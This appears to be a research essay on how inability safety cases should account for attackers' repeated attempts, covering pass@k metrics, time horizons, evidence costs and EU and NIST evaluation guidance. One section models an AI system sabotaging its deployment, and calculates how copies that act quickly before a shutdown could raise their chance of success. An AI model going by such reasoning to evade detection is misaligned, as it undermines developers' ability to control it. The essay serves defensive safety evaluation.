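The cost of finding a flaw also leaves out the cost of turning it into an attack. The FFmpeg flaw they describe in detail would be hard to exploit. In the Linux kernel, the model found many flaws that an attacker could reach remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them because other defences blocked it. It did write exploits that require the attacker to already have an account on the machine.

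Both companies have an interest in these figures. Anthropic benefits when people see its model as powerful, and at publication over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so outsiders could check very few of them. Schneier (2026) writes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the announcement came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". Irregular tests models for AI companies and stands to gain if they adopt its metric or test more extensively. Irregular's definition of cost per success is simple arithmetic that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but independent replication would make the dollar amounts more convincing.

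### When the AI system is the attacker

If the harm comes from the AI system itself, as with the data-poisoning agent that Balesni and colleagues imagined, the metric should reflect how many opportunities the system gets during deployment. An outside attacker's budget is irrelevant in this case.

Failure may have worse consequences for an AI system than for a human attacker. A company that catches one copy of a model committing sabotage can withdraw every copy, whereas arresting one hacker doesn't stop the others. The copies therefore resemble a single attacker more than many independent ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of causing a shutdown, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 9%, even with unlimited attempts.

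That calculation assumes an immediate shutdown. If the copies make fifty more attempts after a failure exposes them but before the company stops them, the chance of at least one success rises from 9% to 45%. A system running in thousands of places could make those fifty attempts within minutes.

These figures depend on the developer reacting, so they belong in a control argument. In an inability argument, d must be zero. Pass@1 is the wrong metric for either argument unless the system gets only one attempt.

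### When reliability matters

Reliability matters most to an attacker who would lose more from failure than they would gain from success. If a success is worth V and a failure costs L, an attempt is worthwhile on average only if

p > L / (V + L).

An attacker who loses nine times as much from a failure as they gain from a success needs a success rate above 90% to come out ahead on average. If a plan requires several such attempts to all succeed, pass^k is the right measure. At a 90% success rate, ten attempts all succeed only 35% of the time. Pass^k also fits an AI system that has to get past every check in a series to stay hidden.

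Time horizons summarise reliability as a task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length for 80% success. Even 80% may be too low for work that nobody checks. In its January 2026 discussion of the measure's limitations, METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating, particularly when errors are serious and hard to detect.

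A 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry and reliably check whether an attempt worked, and an agent achieves that rate on tasks much longer than its 50% or 80% horizon. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the chance of failure is constant for each minute a task takes an expert, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* suggests, the model would succeed 10% of the time on tasks of about two and three quarter hours. Ten attempts would then give a 65% chance of success, if every task of that length were equally hard for the model.

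How far the horizon stretches depends heavily on the assumed curve. METR's own formula, which METR (2026) set out in March, puts the horizon at success rate p at

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. The table applies it to a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two. The Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task, passes through the same two points. The half-life model has only one adjustable number, so it can match only the 50% horizon.

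| Success rate per attempt | METR's curve | Weibull curve | Constant half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 10% | 128 hours | 55 hours | 33 hours |
| 1% | 2,070 hours | 147 hours | 66 hours |

At a 1% success rate, METR's curve gives about a year of human work and the Weibull curve about a month. METR found that the two curve types predicted held-out results about equally well, and its test suite contains no task longer than thirty hours, so the data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. Even the measured horizons are sensitive to the fit. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

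Retries may also help less than any of these curves suggests. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the model can never complete the tasks it always failed, unlimited retries would raise its score from about 50% to about 67%. But METR now typically makes six runs per task, and six failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%, so a persistent attacker might be able to complete some of those tasks.

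*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why a horizon curve can't resolve this. Ord has withdrawn his half-life hypothesis and now thinks that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. The paper argues that the same curve would also appear if tasks of equal length simply differed in difficulty, and that only repeated runs of the same tasks can separate the two explanations. A developer should therefore not treat a 50% or 80% horizon as the upper limit of what a persistent attacker could do, or try to calculate that limit from the curve. Repeated runs on tasks beyond the horizon would be much better evidence.

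The table matches metrics to the main kinds of threat.

| Threat | Cost of a failed attempt | Verifier | Fitting metric | Main error of the usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit on a copy of the target | Computing only | A crash or a working exploit | Pass@k for the attempts the attacker can afford, or cost per success | Pass@1 or an 80% horizon makes the model look incapable |
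| Breaking into one monitored network | May end the campaign | Access to the system | p / (p + (1 − p)d) | Pass@k ignores detection, and pass@1 ignores retries before detection |
| Covert operation against one sensitive target | Exposure and loss of access | Access, but with no second chance after failure | Pass@1 after practice on a copy, or pass^k if several attempts must all work | Pass@k greatly overstates the chance of success |
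| Attacks on many organisations | Moving to another target | Access or payment | Total attempts × p, with cost per success | Success per target hides the total number of victims |
| Novice laboratory work | Weeks of work and scarce materials | Weak until the experiment ends | Chance of success over the experiments the novice can carry out | Pass@k counts correct answers the novice can't recognise |
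| Sabotage by the AI system | Possible shutdown of every copy | Often weak, since the system may not see the outcome | Chance of any success over all opportunities in deployment | Pass@1 treats a year of opportunities as one |

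## How should an inability claim state the attempts it covers?

After choosing a metric that fits the threat, a developer must also state the attacker and the number of attempts in the claim. Otherwise the same test result could support the claim for one attacker but not for another. Goemans and colleagues give an example of a claim specific enough to test at the bottom of their cyber template: "the AI System did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline" on the vulnerability discovery suite.

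### The claim rewritten

A version that states its attempts might read as follows:

> A technical non-expert has at most a 5% chance of solving any given challenge in the discovery suite within 100 attempts. This assumes that the person spends up to $1,000 on runs of the AI system, at $10 per run, and starts again from the beginning after every failure. The test results support the 5% limit with 95% confidence.

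The actor and the $1,000 come from the template. The number of attempts would also fit into the template without changing its structure, because Goemans and colleagues' definition of a "realistic setting" for using the system already includes the computing budget. The rewritten claim covers only an attacker who starts over after each failure, not one who can save progress and retry a single step.

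This claim is stricter than the original. A model that always solved three of the suite's 20 challenges and never solved the rest would stay below an apprentice baseline of eight but exceed the 5% limit on those three. The rewritten claim therefore only makes sense for challenges that a non-expert could not solve alone.

The 5% is part of the claim, and the 95% describes the strength of the evidence for it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues use an assurance method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, and cite their advice that anyone who wants a numerical conclusion should put the number in the claim and argue for it explicitly. The 95% covers only chance variation between runs, so the developer has to argue separately that the challenges resemble real infrastructure.

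Goemans and colleagues deliberately avoided a numerical threshold for overall risk because they thought connecting test results to one would suggest a rigour nobody can yet achieve. This is a good reason not to turn the 5% into a yearly probability of catastrophe. But it applies much less to a claim about test challenges, where the evidence is already a count of successes and failures.

### What the evidence would cost

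The assumed price of $10 per attempt is realistic for isolated hacking challenges, since AISI reported a similar average for runs of up to 50 million tokens. At this price, $1,000 pays for 100 attempts. If every test run fails, the developer needs about 58 runs for each attempt the attacker can make, or about 5,840 runs per challenge. These would cost $58,400, and a suite of 20 challenges would cost almost $1.2 million.

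The price per run makes little difference to the developer's total cost, which is always about 58 times the attacker's budget. If runs cost more, the attacker can afford proportionally fewer attempts, so the developer needs proportionally fewer failed runs. At $168 per run, the median cost reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network, the attacker can afford five attempts and the developer needs 292 failed runs, which cost $49,000. For the template's moderately resourced nation-state, which can spend $10 million, meeting the same standard would cost the developer $584 million per challenge.

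A safe model could also fail this test by bad luck. A model with a true success rate of one in 10,000 would give the attacker only a 1% chance of success over 100 attempts, but it would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,840 runs and so failing the test. If the developer plans from the start for about 9,250 runs and allows one success, the evidence is equally strong and the same model passes 76% of the time, but the test costs $92,500.

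The developer has to fix this rule before testing. Someone who plans 5,840 runs, sees a success and then extends the test gives the model a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes preregistration as best practice, where researchers agree on their approach before they collect data.

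### When runs become cheaper

The price of a run can fall after the developer releases the model. The table shows how a lower price affects the claim if the attacker still has $1,000 and the developer's evidence is still 5,840 failed runs.

| Price per run | Attempts for $1,000 | Highest chance of success the evidence allows | Failed runs needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | 5% | 5,840 |
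| $5 | 200 | 9.8% | 11,700 |
| $1 | 1,000 | 40% | 58,400 |
| $0.10 | 10,000 | 99.4% | 584,000 |

A developer who expects the price of a run to fall tenfold could do all 58,400 runs now, for $584,000 at today's price. It would be much cheaper to wait until a run costs $1 and then add the missing 52,600 runs for $52,600. The original failures still count as long as the model and the test set-up haven't changed.

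Waiting only works if the developer can still act on the result. Goemans and colleagues want a safety case to include a protocol for revising it when circumstances change, and another for taking the system offline quickly. The price of a run would be a good trigger for revision because anyone can look it up. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so Goemans and colleagues expect more foresight in the safety case for an open model. Its developer should probably base the test on the lowest price likely while the model is in use, and pay for the larger test this requires.

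### Does a large enough budget defeat every claim?

The chance of success is almost never exactly zero, so a critic can defeat almost any inability claim by assuming a larger attacker budget. The 5,840 failures that support a 5% limit on the chance of success for an attacker with $1,000 are also compatible with a 95% chance for an attacker with $58,400. Calling the model unable at the smaller budget may therefore seem arbitrary.

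A developer can reply that a safety case is about risk from plausible attackers, and no attacker has unlimited money. This seems right to me, though incomplete, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

The budget is hard to choose. The template's budgets jump from $1,000 to at least $1 million, with an undefined "cybersecurity expert" in between, so a criminal group with $50,000 fits no defined category. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the system performs poorly on, and a developer would have the same incentive to choose a small budget.

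An attempt budget for one attacker also doesn't account for the number of attackers. If a developer wants to keep the chance that any of 50 non-experts succeeds at 5%, it has to treat them as one attacker with 5,000 attempts, which raises the cost of the evidence to $2.9 million per challenge.

### Comparing with the same person without AI

Another reply is that a persistent person would eventually succeed without AI too. The risk then depends on how much the system adds to that person's chance of success, which is also how the template frames it. The comparison has to give both sides the same resources, because the side with the higher success rate per attempt can still be less likely to succeed overall.

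Suppose a non-expert working alone needs eight hours per attempt and succeeds on 0.1% of attempts. Four weeks of full-time work allow 20 attempts, which give a 2% chance of at least one success. The AI system succeeds on only 0.05% of attempts, but $1,000 pays for 100 attempts, which give a 4.9% chance. The system therefore more than doubles the person's chance of success, even though its success rate per attempt is half the person's.

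With unlimited attempts, both chances approach 100% and the difference disappears. But to reach a 95% chance, the person would need more than twelve years of full-time work. The AI system would need about 6,000 runs, which would cost $60,000, and many of them could run at once. The comparison therefore answers the objection only after the developer has set limits on money and time. It doesn't help when the person has practically no chance alone, because any success with AI is then an increase over what the person could do without it.

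It also matters whether "without AI" means without any AI system or only without the new one. If attackers can already use a similar model, the new one may add little. A developer who argues this should compare the two models over the attacker's full number of attempts, because models with equal scores on a single attempt can differ greatly after a hundred.

### Giving people the same number of attempts

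If the claim keeps the apprentice baseline, a fair comparison seems to require giving the apprentices as many attempts as the model. But apprentices remember their earlier sessions, so they can't start each attempt fresh as a model can.

Evaluators could instead recruit ten apprentices for one session each. If each had a 20% chance of solving a challenge and their results were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one solved it. However, that is the success rate of a team of ten, and the template's threshold concerns a single apprentice. Giving one person a hundred four-hour sessions would take 400 hours per challenge, which few volunteers would accept.

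Comparing the model and a person over equal attempts can also hide the advantage that makes the model dangerous. A model might finish a hundred runs in an afternoon, whereas a person would need months. Giving the person a hundred attempts too would raise the human baseline and make the model look safer without making it less useful to an attacker. It is probably better to match resources. The model would get $1,000 worth of runs, and the apprentice would get the several weeks that the template allows. Even this is expensive, and the International Network's guide adds that human baselines should be statistically robust, so a handful of participants would not be enough.

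### Cheaper evidence

Most developers won't pay $58,400 for each challenge, so they need other ways to support the same limit. One is to test an easier version of the challenge. If the model would succeed at least ten times as often on the easier version, 585 failed runs on it support the original 5% limit, at a cost of $5,850. If it would succeed a hundred times as often, 57 failed runs are enough, at a cost of $570.

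The saving depends entirely on that multiplier, which a developer could estimate from a stronger model that can do both versions. Suppose the easier version leaves out one step, which the stronger model passes 10% of the time. That gives a multiplier of ten, which is probably cautious because a weaker model will usually pass the step less often. But a weaker model may use a shortcut that the stronger one doesn't. The method also stops working once the weaker model starts solving the easier version.

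Partial-progress scores record how far each failed run got, which a count of failures leaves out. Fifty failed runs put an upper limit of 5.8% on the success rate whether every run stopped at the second of ten steps or five of them reached the ninth, though the first result is much more reassuring. Partial scores can't establish a 5% limit over 100 attempts without assumptions about the remaining steps, so they are better for deciding where to test further. A developer could run each of the 20 challenges 30 times for $6,000, then spend the rest of the budget on those the model came closest to solving. The 5% limit would then cover only the challenges that received the extra runs.

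Evaluators can set a numerical limit on an attacker's chance of success at a much lower cost by starting the model from saved states. Suppose a challenge has four compulsory milestones, each costing $2.50 to attempt. An attacker who can save progress gets 400 tries for $1,000 and can divide them freely among the milestones. The table shows how many failed runs are needed to conclude, with 95% confidence, that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, assuming that tries are independent and the model passes the other milestones easily.

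| Milestones at which every test run fails | Failed runs in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 880 | $2,200 |
| 3 | 1,470 | $3,700 |
| 2 | 3,370 | $8,400 |
| 1 | 23,400 | $58,400 |

With four hard milestones, the test takes less than a twenty-fifth of the effort of testing the whole challenge, even though it covers an attacker who can save progress. This reduction shrinks as the model learns to pass more milestones and disappears when only one hard one remains. It also disappears if the model can bypass a milestone, so evaluators should make some complete runs to look for other routes.

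Extrapolating from measured curves is the weakest of these methods for an inability claim, because a curve fitted to the whole suite may miss the one challenge the model can occasionally solve. A developer could still use the curve to predict how many successes a larger test should produce, then run part of that test to check the prediction.

For a long attack, combining an easier version with saved states seems most practical. A reviewer can examine the assumptions behind both, and a few hundred complete runs would test some of them directly.

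### What official guidance requires

The most detailed official text on this question is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts wrote the code to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

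Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires signatories to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". It mentions adapting test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task, but gives no number of attempts. Repeated attempts seem to count as a way of adapting test-time compute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practices with this appendix, gives pass@5 results as an example.

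However, an inability claim needs more test runs than the number of attempts the attacker makes, since meeting the 5% limit takes about 58 failed runs for each attempt. Appendix 3.4 requires computing budgets large enough for "parallel execution, and re-runs", but again gives no number.

A developer can also state the attempts under other parts of the chapter. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. Measure 7.2 requires the developer's report to the EU's AI Office to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification for release "would no longer hold". For the rewritten claim, one such condition would be the price of a run falling below $10. Under Measure 7.3, the report must explain how the developer scored each evaluation and how the scores compare with any human baselines, but the people and the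 model don't have to get equal attempts or resources.

Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model succeeds once in a thousand runs, five random samples will almost certainly show only failures. The developer must also add any runs that materially inform understanding of a risk. These should include a rare success, but the developer has to recognise its importance first.

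In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on benchmark evaluations. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST invited comments until the end of March.

The International Network's guide, which builds on AI 800-2, warns evaluators who use pass@k that "the number of attempts affects results". It recommends that they run several trials per item and document both the metric and how they combine the trials. For risk assessment, the guide suggests worst-case statistics, which suit cases where an attacker can pick the easiest target.

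But the guide advises balancing the number of trials against the evaluator's budget, while an inability claim needs a number based on the attacker's. It also recommends tuning prompts on different tasks from those used for the final score. This keeps a benchmark fair, but an attacker can tune prompts on the actual target, so the final score may understate what the attacker could achieve. The guide does not cover how to interpret results. It also does not cover tests of agents, which provide most of the evidence for cyber inability claims, though it notes that many of its practices apply to agents.

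Goemans and colleagues cite METR's guidelines on elicitation. As they describe them, evaluators should keep improving prompts, training and supporting software until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. This rule is sensible for deciding when to stop improving an agent, but it doesn't determine how many times to run the finished one. The average score on a suite can level off after a few attempts even though the model would solve another challenge on its two-hundredth attempt.

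Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that published standards for car electronics and aircraft software can define how much assurance a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for frontier AI, so each developer has to choose and defend its own equivalents of the 5% limit, the 95% confidence and the 100 attempts.
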